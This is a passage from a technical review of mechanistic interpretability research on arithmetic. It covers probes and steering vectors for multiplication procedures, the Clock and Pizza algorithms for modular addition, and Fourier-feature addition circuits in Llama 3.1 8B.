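To check whether the probe detects only correctness, Hong and colleagues compared solutions that followed the partial products to a wrong answer with solutions that reached the right answer by recall. The probe scored the wrong solutions higher on average, at 0.585 against 0.340 in Qwen3-8B and 0.595 against 0.496 in Gemma, whereas a probe for correctness should score the recalled solutions higher. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than correctness, though the gap in Gemma is small.

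The probe could still be detecting the operands, since a model may well recall 20 × 30 but need the partial products for 87 × 96. Holding the operands fixed is difficult because they largely determine the label.

As a second check, Hong and colleagues measured how much each attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, attended to the partial products while the model wrote the sum. They averaged this measure over the five heads that best separated the two labels in the training data, then classified each solution by comparing the average with a threshold. The classifications agreed with the corruption test on 78.4 per cent of Gemma's solutions, 73.0 per cent of Llama's and 65.3 per cent of Qwen3-8B's. The Qwen figure is no better than the agreement from labelling every solution as following the procedure, which is about 66 per cent.

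Hong and colleagues changed the written numbers but never added the probe direction to the activations or removed it, so these experiments do not test whether the direction has a causal effect. Their closest test was to fine-tune the models using the probe's output as part of the training signal. Among solutions that moved towards better agreement between the written steps and the probe's verdict, wrong partial products changed the output 72.0 per cent of the time, up from 29.0 per cent before training. The probe's verdicts therefore correspond to a real dependence on the written numbers. This supports the claim that the probe can read this one distinction from the activations, but it does not test whether the direction can steer the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

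### A carry that probes can read but not change

A related experiment on addition did test a probe direction causally, but the test failed. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied carries in the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. In 47 + 38, for example, the units add up to 15, so a 1 carries into the tens column. Linear probes at the last token of the prompt identified the carry into a column with an average accuracy of 71.1 per cent in an early version of the model and 73.8 per cent in the final one, compared with 57.3 per cent for always guessing the more common value.

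Dalton then tried to flip the carry. Let u be the probe's direction, let c be the true carry (0 or 1), and let m₀ and m₁ be the average components along u for problems without and with a carry. The intervention is

h′ = h + (m₁₋c − h·u)u

This sets the component along u to the value typical of the opposite carry and leaves everything orthogonal to u unchanged. If the model used this component to record the carry, erasing the carry in 47 + 38 should move its answer from 85 towards 75. Dalton picked 73 problems in which flipping the carry should change exactly one digit, and compared the effect with that of equally large shifts along random orthogonal directions. The difference in log-probability was 0.004 for the early version and −0.002 for the final one, neither distinguishable from zero. An effect of 0.004 would raise the odds of the altered answer by 0.4 per cent.

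Two stronger interventions also failed. The first swapped a learned subspace between problems with opposite carries. The subspace took up about half of the model's 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping it produced the predicted answer in only 1.6 per cent of cases for the early version and 12.5 per cent for the final one. The second used patching, which replaces some of one run's activations with those from another. Patching eight consecutive tokens never produced the full predicted answer.

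The probes were not very accurate, and Dalton trained them on at most 192 problems, so their directions were presumably noisy. The probe-based intervention also changed only one token and one layer at a time, and the model may store a carry in several places. Still, a carry is far simpler than a procedure. If we can read a carry from the activations but can't use it to steer the model, the same could easily be true of long multiplication.

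### Three ways to extract a direction

When a model reads problem x with an instruction to use procedure p, h(x, p) is its activation at one layer and the last prompt token. The symbol q stands for what p is compared with, such as another procedure or a neutral instruction.

The simplest recipe is the difference of means:

v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ, p) − (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ, q)

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the two averages can cover different prompts. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) applies it at the last prompt token, scales the result to length 1, and trains a separate probe to measure detection.

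Using the same problems in both averages keeps information about the operands out of the vector. For example, a coordinate that only records whether both factors are near a round number cancels to 0.

A difference of means cannot distinguish two procedures whose activations have the same average, even if they differ in other ways. For example, a coordinate might be +1 when the model rounds up, −1 when it rounds down, and 0 when it multiplies digit by digit. If the model rounds up and down equally often, rounding and digit-by-digit multiplication both average 0 on that coordinate. Pham and colleagues make this point in general terms and propose a non-linear transformation of the activations to recover such differences.

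A linear probe instead learns a weight vector w and a constant b so that

P(p given h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and w divided by its length is the direction. It generally differs from the difference of means. If the activations for both procedures have the same covariance matrix S, the best linear classifier has w proportional to S⁻¹v, which points along v for every v only if the activations vary equally in all directions. Take v = (1, 0), so that the procedures differ only in the first coordinate, and let both coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. Then w is proportional to (1, −0.8). The probe subtracts the second coordinate because it helps to predict the noise in the first. That improves reading, but adding w to the activations would also push the second coordinate, in which the procedures don't differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal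 Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, build their directions from means for this reason.

The remaining recipe averages the outputs of selected attention heads. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, credit earlier work with showing that a few heads can carry a compact representation of a task. If oⱼ(x, p) is what head j adds to the residual stream at the last prompt token, and H is a small set of heads, a procedure vector would be

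v = Σ over j in H of (1/n) Σ oⱼ(xᵢ, p)

Researchers can use patching to select the attention heads. They copy one head's output at a time from a run with the instruction into a run without it, and keep the heads that move the model furthest towards the procedure. This builds a causal test into the extraction, but before starting the search, researchers need a way to measure which procedure the model is using.

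All three recipes are meant to find one vector that works across problems, but Mehrafarin and Konstas's results suggest that such a vector may not exist. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run that answered the same question directly, and sorted the activations by whether copying them produced the right answer. For each question, they computed a direction by subtracting half the average of the failures from the average of the successes. Rotating the last prompt activation to point along this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's mean accuracy on 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent.

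A vector built from one question can carry information about that question, possibly even its answer. For example, a vector extracted from 49 × 51 under a rounding instruction might encode the estimate 2,500 and be useless for 87 × 96. A vector counts as a procedure direction only if it works on problems that weren't used to extract it.

### How the reference point changes the cosines

The effect of the reference point on the cosines can be worked out exactly. Let μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ be the average activations under instructions to use long multiplication, splitting and rounding. Subtracting their common mean μ̄ gives centred vectors aᵢ = μᵢ − μ̄, which sum to zero. If they all have length r, then

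0 = |a₁ + a₂ + a₃|² = 3r² + 2(a₁·a₂ + a₁·a₃ + a₂·a₃)

Since a₁ + a₂ = −a₃ and each vector has length r, squaring both sides gives 2r² + 2a₁·a₂ = r². The cosine between a₁ and a₂ is therefore −1/2, and the same holds for the other pairs. The three vectors lie in a plane and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, whatever the model does with the instructions.

If k centred vectors have equal length, the average cosine between pairs of them is −1/(k − 1). The same is true when a researcher subtracts the mean of all the other groups, as *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) does for 11 languages. This gives k/(k − 1) times the centred vector, so only the length changes. If the 11 vectors are equally long, their average cosine is −0.1.

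Suppose instead that the reference is a neutral prompt with average activation μ₀. Each procedure vector is then vᵢ = μᵢ − μ₀ = s + aᵢ, where s = μ̄ − μ₀ is the same for all three. If s is orthogonal to the centred vectors, the cosine between any two procedure vectors is

(|s|² − r²/2) / (|s|² + r²)

| Length of the shared part s, relative to r | Cosine between procedure vectors |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
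| 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.70 |

The shared part could come simply from the prompt containing any instruction about method. If the neutral prompt contains only the problem, s will probably be long and the cosines high. Adding "solve this carefully, step by step" to the neutral prompt would probably shorten s and lower the cosines, although the model's activations under the three procedure instructions would not change. The vectors are orthogonal only when s is about 0.71 times as long as r.

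A useful measurement would therefore include the lengths of s and r as well as the cosines, and compare them with the values for three rewordings of one procedure. If the procedures differ systematically, r should be much longer for the three procedures than for the rewordings.

### Close precedents for a direct test

No published experiment, at least since mid-2025, appears to have extracted an activation direction for each of several arithmetic procedures and added it to change which procedure a model uses. The nearest work is Altabaa and Lafferty's *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026). They built tasks that a model can solve by several strategies, including summing lists and solving linear equations, and could decode information about the strategy from the original model's activations. To control the strategy, however, they trained an additional input representing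 the strategy and a low-rank update to the model's weights. It remains unknown whether adding a vector to the original model's activations would also control the strategy.

Mohapatra and Bassett came closer to the right design, but they studied a simpler choice. Each of their prompts listed three facts about a graph, with an instruction to report either fact 1 or fact 2. They averaged the activations under each instruction and took the difference between the two averages. They used only graphs for which both instructions have the same answer, so the difference could not contain the answer. They then added this difference to the model's activations without changing the written instruction. In both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-14B, the edit switched the answer on all 512 test prompts where the two facts differed and preserved it on all 512 where they agreed. The test prompts used new names for the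 graph's nodes, and random edits changed no answers.

This result is very clean for a steering experiment, but it has a simple explanation. The two prompts differ in a single digit, and the edit covers that digit's token and every token after it. The edit may effectively replace a 1 with a 2 early in the network, so that the model proceeds as if given the other instruction. A plain multiplication problem has no instruction to replace, so steering the procedure is harder.

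### A proposed test with three procedures

A direct test could present problems of all three kinds, such as 49 × 51, 47 × 60 and 87 × 96, with each of the three procedure instructions and with a neutral one. The model won't always comply, so the researcher should keep only problems on which it follows all three instructions. Dropping only the failed trials would bring back the operand confound, because the model probably fails to round and fails to split on different problems.

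The instructions differ in wording, so a vector for rounding might represent only the word "round". It would help to write several paraphrases of each instruction and hold some out for testing. *Representation Without Control* (2026) goes further and tests its direction on prompts written by another company's model. A stricter control adapts an idea from *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), which keeps a direction fixed and changes which answer each letter stands for. The prompt could describe the three procedures in varying order as methods A, B and C, then end with "use method B". If the extracted vector still sorts prompts by procedure when the letters change, it doesn't merely encode the letter.

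The activations should come from the last prompt token, before the model has written anything. Once the model has written "50² = 2,500", a probe can identify rounding from the text. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) uses the last prompt token to compare the same input with and without a cue to reason. The probe in Hong and colleagues works after the model has written the partial products, so it could be relying on that text.

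The next step is to add the vector to the model's activations at the last prompt token only, on problems given without any instruction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes the more common practice of adding a vector at every step of generation, but that would keep pushing the model towards particular words. The test problems should include a kind of operand that wasn't used to extract the vector. For example, a rounding vector built from problems like 49 × 51 and 47 × 60 would have to work on 87 × 96. The controls should include random vectors of the same length, the vectors for the other two procedures, and a vector for the format of a worked solution, similar to the formatting adapter that Balter and colleagues trained. Because steering vectors often work on some inputs and not others, the results for individual problems matter as well as the average.

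The three procedures make different predictions for 87 × 96 = 8,352:

| Procedure | Intermediate values | Answer after a typical slip |
|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 522 and 7,830 | 8,312 (carry dropped in 87 × 6) |
| Splitting 87 into 80 + 7 | 7,680 and 672 | 7,680 (smaller product omitted) |
| Rounding 96 to 100 | 8,700 and 348 | 8,700 (correction omitted) |

Even if the rounding vector makes the model write "8,700 − 348", it may not have changed the calculation. The corruption test can settle this by replacing 8,700 with 8,703. If the model is really subtracting, it should then answer 8,355. If it still answers 8,352, the vector has changed what the model writes but not how it gets the answer.

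When the model answers without written steps, its errors can reveal the procedure, but collecting enough of them could take a long time. Balter and colleagues examined their adapters' wrong answers and found only 12 omitted partial products in the 30B model and 8 in the 235B model, and no dropped carries. Measuring the probability the model gives each wrong answer in the table would be faster. A rounding vector should raise the probability of 8,700 more than that of 8,312 or 7,680. The increase should also be larger than for 8,600 or 8,800, since otherwise the vector may simply favour round numbers.

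Researchers could also probe the activations for the intermediate values. Steering towards rounding should make 8,700 easier to detect and 522 harder. Patching in a value from another problem would then test whether the model uses it. If the model uses 8,700, replacing it with 8,800 should change the answer to 8,452. That result would be strong evidence, but a failure would be hard to interpret, given how Dalton's attempts to change a carry turned out.

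Even if all this worked, the vector might represent being told to round, which could differ from whatever makes a model round without being told to. One could test this by having the model solve each problem many times without instructions on how to solve it, and counting how often it rounds. The activation at the last prompt token is the same every time, because the model has not yet generated any tokens, so it can't predict whether a particular solution will use rounding. But across problems of the same kind, the model should round more often on those where the activation has a larger component along the rounding vector. If it doesn't, the vector represents the instruction rather than what makes the model round without one.

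## Modular addition: two algorithms found in small networks

Nobody has traced every step a large language model takes when it multiplies without writing anything down, but researchers have trained networks on modular addition that are small enough to trace from input to answer. They have described two algorithms in these networks, so we can see how two procedures for the same task differ internally.

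Modular addition is clock arithmetic. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 13 and the clock starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P.

### Adding numbers as angles

One way to add modulo P is to place the numbers 0 to P − 1 evenly around a circle, so that n sits at the angle n × 360°/P and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the start, so the resulting angle is that of the sum's remainder after division by P.

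A network that stores coordinates needs a formula for the coordinates of the combined angle. Suppose a sits at angle α and b at angle β. Rotating the circle by α takes (1, 0) to (cos α, sin α) and (0, 1) to (−sin α, cos α). The point for b is cos β × (1, 0) + sin β × (0, 1), so the rotation takes it to

cos β × (cos α, sin α) + sin β × (−sin α, cos α)

This rotated point lies at α + β, which gives

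cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the 12-hour clock, 10 sits at 300° and has coordinates (0.5, −0.87), while 3 sits at 90° and has coordinates (0, 1). The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, the position of 1.

The network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the candidate with the highest logit. The dot product of the result with the point for c is the cosine of the angle between them. In the example, this cosine is 1 for c = 1, 0.87 for the neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7.

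### The algorithm in a one-layer transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The network has a residual stream of 128 numbers and a feed-forward block of 512 neurons. Trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs, it memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the other pairs jumped only after roughly 10,000 passes. This delayed jump is called grokking. The circuit for the general solution had been growing gradually between memorisation and the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration that researchers can track a mechanism before behaviour changes.

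Nanda and colleagues looked for repeating patterns in the weights by splitting the embeddings (the vectors the network assigns to the input numbers) into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network in effect places each number on five circles, one for each of these frequencies. On the circle for frequency k, moving from n to n + 1 covers k/113 of a turn. Directions that encode numbers in this way are called Fourier features, and large language models have them too.

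One circle isn't enough to identify the correct answer, because some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same error scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from all five circles, and only the correct answer scores high on every one.

The angle formulas require products such as cos α cos β, which attention can compute. An attention head multiplies a vector from each token by a weight that sets how much that token contributes. In two of the network's four heads, both the weight and the vector are waves of the same frequency, so multiplying them gives the required products.

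Nanda and colleagues identified ten directions in the activations of the feed-forward block's 512 neurons, two for each frequency. The component along one direction in each pair follows the cosine of the combined angle, and the component along the other follows its sine. These functions explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the components. Keeping only the ten components halved the network's loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

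The network clearly depends on these ten directions, unlike the carry directions that Dalton's probe found, which had no measurable effect. The ten directions encode the sum, but none of them encodes which procedure the network is using. Changing the components from those for 20 to those for 21 should change the answer to 21, but the network would still have computed it by adding angles.

### The Clock and the Pizza

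Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described another one, the Pizza, which doesn't multiply the two inputs. It begins with the same points on a circle but takes their average. Writing w for 2πk/P, the angle of one step, the average is

m = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average therefore lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the answer. The averages of all pairs with the same sum modulo P fall on the same line. The region around each line forms two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

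On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both equal 1. The points for 10 and 3 average to (0.25, 0.07), at 15°. The points for 5 and 8 average to (−0.68, −0.18), at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°, because 390° is the same angle as 30°.

The network can double the angle approximately by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If m = (x, y), one version computes

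first coordinate = |x| − |y|
second coordinate = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 10 and 3 this gives (0.18, 0.09), and for 5 and 8 it gives (0.50, 0.26). Both lie at about 27°, close enough to 30° for 1 to score highest. A ReLU layer can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Trained networks use more terms than this. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, a single circle used 44 neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that add the two embeddings, and finds a similar doubling in individual neurons. If a neuron's input weights form a wave shifted by an angle φ, its output weights form a wave shifted by 2φ. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so the errors largely cancel.

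The logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the length of the average, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 9 and 3 average to the centre, and so do 10 and 4, although the answers are 0 and 2. The Pizza algorithm can't distinguish these pairs from the average alone.

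### Tests that separate them

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention always gives both numbers the same weight. Both models learned to add modulo 59 with perfect accuracy, so the researchers couldn't tell from the answers which algorithm each model used.

| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
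| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are equal and their cosine is 1. In the Clock formula, the gradients point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their cosine is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. The standard network's 33 per cent is far below the Pizza's 100 per cent but above the Clock's average of zero, which suggests that this network was not a pure Clock.

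Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the logit's average variation among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference, divided by its variation among all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts.

For the remaining test, Zhong and colleagues kept only selected circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8 per cent of problems, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. When they isolated circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

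### Varying the attention

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these two extremes. They replaced the attention matrix M with rM + (1 − r)J, where J is a matrix of ones and r, the attention rate, runs from 0 (constant) to 1 (standard). At a fixed width, the learned algorithm switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as r increased. Wider networks switched at higher values of r. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. The architecture doesn't completely determine the algorithm, since one network with standard attention and a width of 1,024 learned a Pizza after several attempts.

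They also found that one network can run several copies of the Pizza in parallel. Each copy uses a different circle and fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on that circle, but the same pair is usually not opposite on the other circles. This is why accuracy rose from 32.8 per cent with one circle to 91.4 per cent with three.

The evidence that one network can run a Clock and a Pizza together is weaker. Some networks had scores between those typical of the two algorithms, and Zhong and colleagues infer that some circles in these networks may work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They call the networks "possibly hybrid" but did not reverse-engineer one to check.

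### Could adding a vector switch the algorithm?

The Clock and the Pizza start from the same circular representation of numbers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found such circles. But a circular representation doesn't determine which algorithm a network uses. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but works out which month is six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and converting 14 to February.

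The Clock and the Pizza differ in the operation that later layers apply to the embeddings of the two inputs, and the weights fix that operation. The constant-attention network averages the embeddings on every problem, so there is no selection between algorithms for its activations to represent.

In a network that uses the Pizza algorithm, adding a vector to the average would move the point and change the answer, but the network would still run the same algorithm. For 10 and 3, adding (0, 0.5) to the average gives (0.25, 0.57), which lies at about 66°. Doubling this angle gives 132°, and the nearest position on the clock is 4.

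A vector could do more in a network with standard attention. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, each head computes its attention weights by comparing the equals sign with the two numbers. The equals sign is the same in every problem, so one fixed vector could cancel its contribution to the comparison and make the weights equal. The heads would then average their inputs, as in the first step of the Pizza algorithm. But the feed-forward block was trained on the products that attention normally supplies, so it might well fail to carry out the remaining steps.

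A direction could select an algorithm more cleanly if the network already contained a complete circuit for each one, in separate neurons. A neuron outputs ReLU(u·h + c), where h is the activation, u holds the neuron's input weights and c is a constant. Adding a vector v to h changes the sum inside the ReLU by u·v. If this change is negative enough, the neuron outputs zero on every problem. A vector that zeroed every neuron in the Pizza circuit without affecting the others would leave only the Clock circuit active.

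The vector couldn't lie in the plane of the circle, though. The two neurons that together compute |x| have weights of opposite sign on x, so changing x to lower the input to one raises the input to the other. They would also need weights of the same sign on some other coordinate. For example, suppose their weights on three coordinates are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), with no constant term. If x is never larger than 1 in magnitude and the third coordinate is normally zero, adding (0, 0, −5) turns both neurons off.

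A network trained only on modular addition has no obvious reason to learn such a switch, because it never needs to turn a circuit off. A network that used different circuits for different problems would need something similar, such as the router that Balter and colleagues suppose exists for multiplication. Selecting one circuit also preserves accuracy only if that circuit can solve the problem alone. In Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, selecting a single copy of the Pizza would cut accuracy to about a third, so a researcher could easily mistake successful selection for damage.

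### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

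On this account, each frequency in the network supplies an approximate version of one such condition. Its neurons respond to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the network adds the responses to find the number that fits every group. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of P. They found this growth in networks with constant attention, standard attention and no attention.

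They compare the common algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza could likewise be two implementations of one method.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that even the implementations are the same. Each neuron in the first layer receives approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. If the shifts φ and ψ are equal, this becomes

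(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The neuron's input then depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza's average. Across hundreds of training runs, the shifts were usually nearly equal with both standard and constant attention. The group also examined a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. For one frequency, more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in two dimensions, where the inputs formed the same filled disc as in a Pizza. The group concludes that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

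This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have similar first layers, but it doesn't show that they compute the answer in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report statistics on gradient symmetry that show a very strong difference between networks with constant and standard attention, although they describe the distance as small. They also found that some neurons in networks with standard attention receive a term that depends on the combined angle, as the Clock requires.

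The earlier measurements by Nanda and colleagues also fit an ideal Pizza algorithm poorly. If a component followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best-fitting Clock formula would explain 8/π², or 81 per cent, of its variance. For the ten directions, it explained 93 to 98 per cent. Networks with standard attention may therefore fall between the two ideals, mostly adding the points but also multiplying them to some extent.

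The unified view has not replaced the older one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still describes the Clock and the Pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures reach.

The number of algorithms depends on which differences count. McCracken and colleagues describe a single algorithm, but there are two if algorithms are distinguished by the operation applied to the two points. If the choice of frequencies also counts, almost every training run produces a new algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues retrained their network from four other random seeds, each resulting network used a different set of three or four frequencies.

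This is a problem for the claim that different procedures have near-orthogonal directions, because the claim has no definite meaning until "different procedure" is defined. Orthogonality can't be the test. In the network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, parallel copies of the Pizza algorithm used separate dimensions, so directions belonging to different copies could be orthogonal even though every copy follows the same steps.

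A more useful test of whether two algorithms are distinct is whether some intervention affects them differently. If all but one circle is removed, a Pizza fails on pairs of inputs that lie opposite each other on that circle, but a Clock does not. The ideal algorithms are therefore distinct, whatever trained networks use. In multiplication, only an intervention on the digit-level steps, such as changing a carry, could distinguish long multiplication from splitting 51 into 50 + 1.

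### Finding a procedure nobody had named

Nanda and colleagues started from the observation that the weights were periodic, not from a list of candidate algorithms. They then worked out which trigonometric formulas the neurons were computing and checked the result by removing frequencies. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm because the constant-attention network's gradients and logits did not match the Clock algorithm. Neither group found its algorithm the way an unsupervised search for steering vectors would, by adding vectors to activations and observing what changed.

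Conditions for the analysis were unusually good because the researchers could test every possible input, the main networks had only one layer, and waves are a natural way to describe arithmetic on a circle. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis took a great deal of manual work.

Many of the small networks also remain unexplained. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study.

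## Addition in language models: one module or many partial rules

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model has to add in many settings, such as dates, timetables and bills, and it could have learned a different method for each. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. They found that one small group of neurons does much of the addition in all four tasks. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

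### Months as numbers

The ordinary sums used numbers up to 100, and the questions about months, weekdays and hours used offsets of up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. Llama got 97 per cent of the sums right, 65 per cent of the months questions, and 71 per cent of both the weekdays and the hours questions. Most of its mistakes were on questions that run past the end of a cycle. Counting January as 1, it correctly answered every months question with a total of 12 or less, such as three months after June, but only 55 per cent of the others. A model that rotated around a circle of months should be as accurate on four months after November as on four months after January, because both are a third of a turn.

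To find where the model adds, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a small subspace holding one particular quantity. Let h be the activation at the last token of the question being answered, and let h_c be the activation at the same place for another question. The edit is

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_c − h)

where the k columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. It replaces the part of h that lies in the subspace spanned by these vectors and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the edit has the effect that a hypothesis predicts. If a subspace holds the starting month, for example, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

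In arithmetic on months, swapping just eight of the 4,096 dimensions was enough to change the answer as predicted. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer on 93 per cent of held-out pairs, and swapping the offset did so on 98 per cent. Just after the block, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping a subspace for the result now worked on 85 per cent of pairs. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. This result is much cleaner than the one Dalton got by swapping carries in Olmo 3, even though the subspace here is far smaller.

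Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found a similar depth in *All for One* by cutting connections between tokens. In Llama 3 8B, they kept each token from receiving information about the other numbers for the first 15 layers, then let only the last token receive information from the others, and only in the next two layers. The model still solved 99.5 per cent of the three-number sums that it could normally solve, so it evidently doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and bring in the third later. Under the same restrictions, Llama 3.1 8B kept 77 per cent of its correct answers on two-number sums and only 50 per cent on multiplication, so multiplication may rely on additional steps elsewhere.

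### Moving a sum from one task to another

If Llama represents August as 8, then "six months after August" and "6 + 8 =" should produce the same number in its activations. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching activations between the tasks. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a months question, the model tended to answer February, regardless of the original question. Patching from sums worked at least 40 per cent of the time in each of the three other tasks, and for months it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly.

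Patching in the other direction is more informative because it shows that at layer 18 the model has the total but has not yet converted it to a month. Copying the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model output 14, a number that appears in neither question, and never raised the probability of a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, yet they produced different numbers when patched into a sum. These tests are also stronger evidence than the original search, which never trained on pairs from different tasks.

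The intervention produced the expected total in just over 60 per cent of cases. For months questions that the model answers wrongly, such as twenty months after October, it still produced the right total (here 30) 63 per cent of the time. The rates are close, so the model seems to add about as reliably on the questions it gets wrong as on the others. Many of its errors must come from the later conversion, which Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

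The weekday results are less consistent. Totals patched from weekday questions came out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Six circles

Llama represents these totals with Fourier features, like the small networks in the previous section, but with different periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, and proposed that the models add with the Clock algorithm. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict the cosine and sine of 360° × (a + b)/T for every period T up to 150. The clearest signals came from periods that suit decimal numbers, especially 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same circles appeared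 when they applied these probes to questions about months. The 12-month circle was present where the model reads the word "August", but they couldn't reliably find it at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

Each circle represents the total's remainder after division by that circle's period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, uses 6 + 8 as an example. With period 5, the numbers become 1 and 3, which add to 4. With period 10, they stay 6 and 8, and their sum of 14 becomes 4. The total, 14, is the number that matches the remainders on all the circles.

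The cosine of the angle between two numbers on a circle shows how easily that circle can tell them apart:

| Period | 14 and 15 | 14 and 24 | 14 and 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The large circles barely separate 14 from 15, and the small ones can't separate 14 from 24. None of the six can separate 14 from 114, because every period divides 100. This explains why, when Feucht and colleagues patched a total of 14 from a months question into an ordinary sum, the probability of 114 also rose, occasionally above that of 14. Months questions never involve totals above 36, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds.

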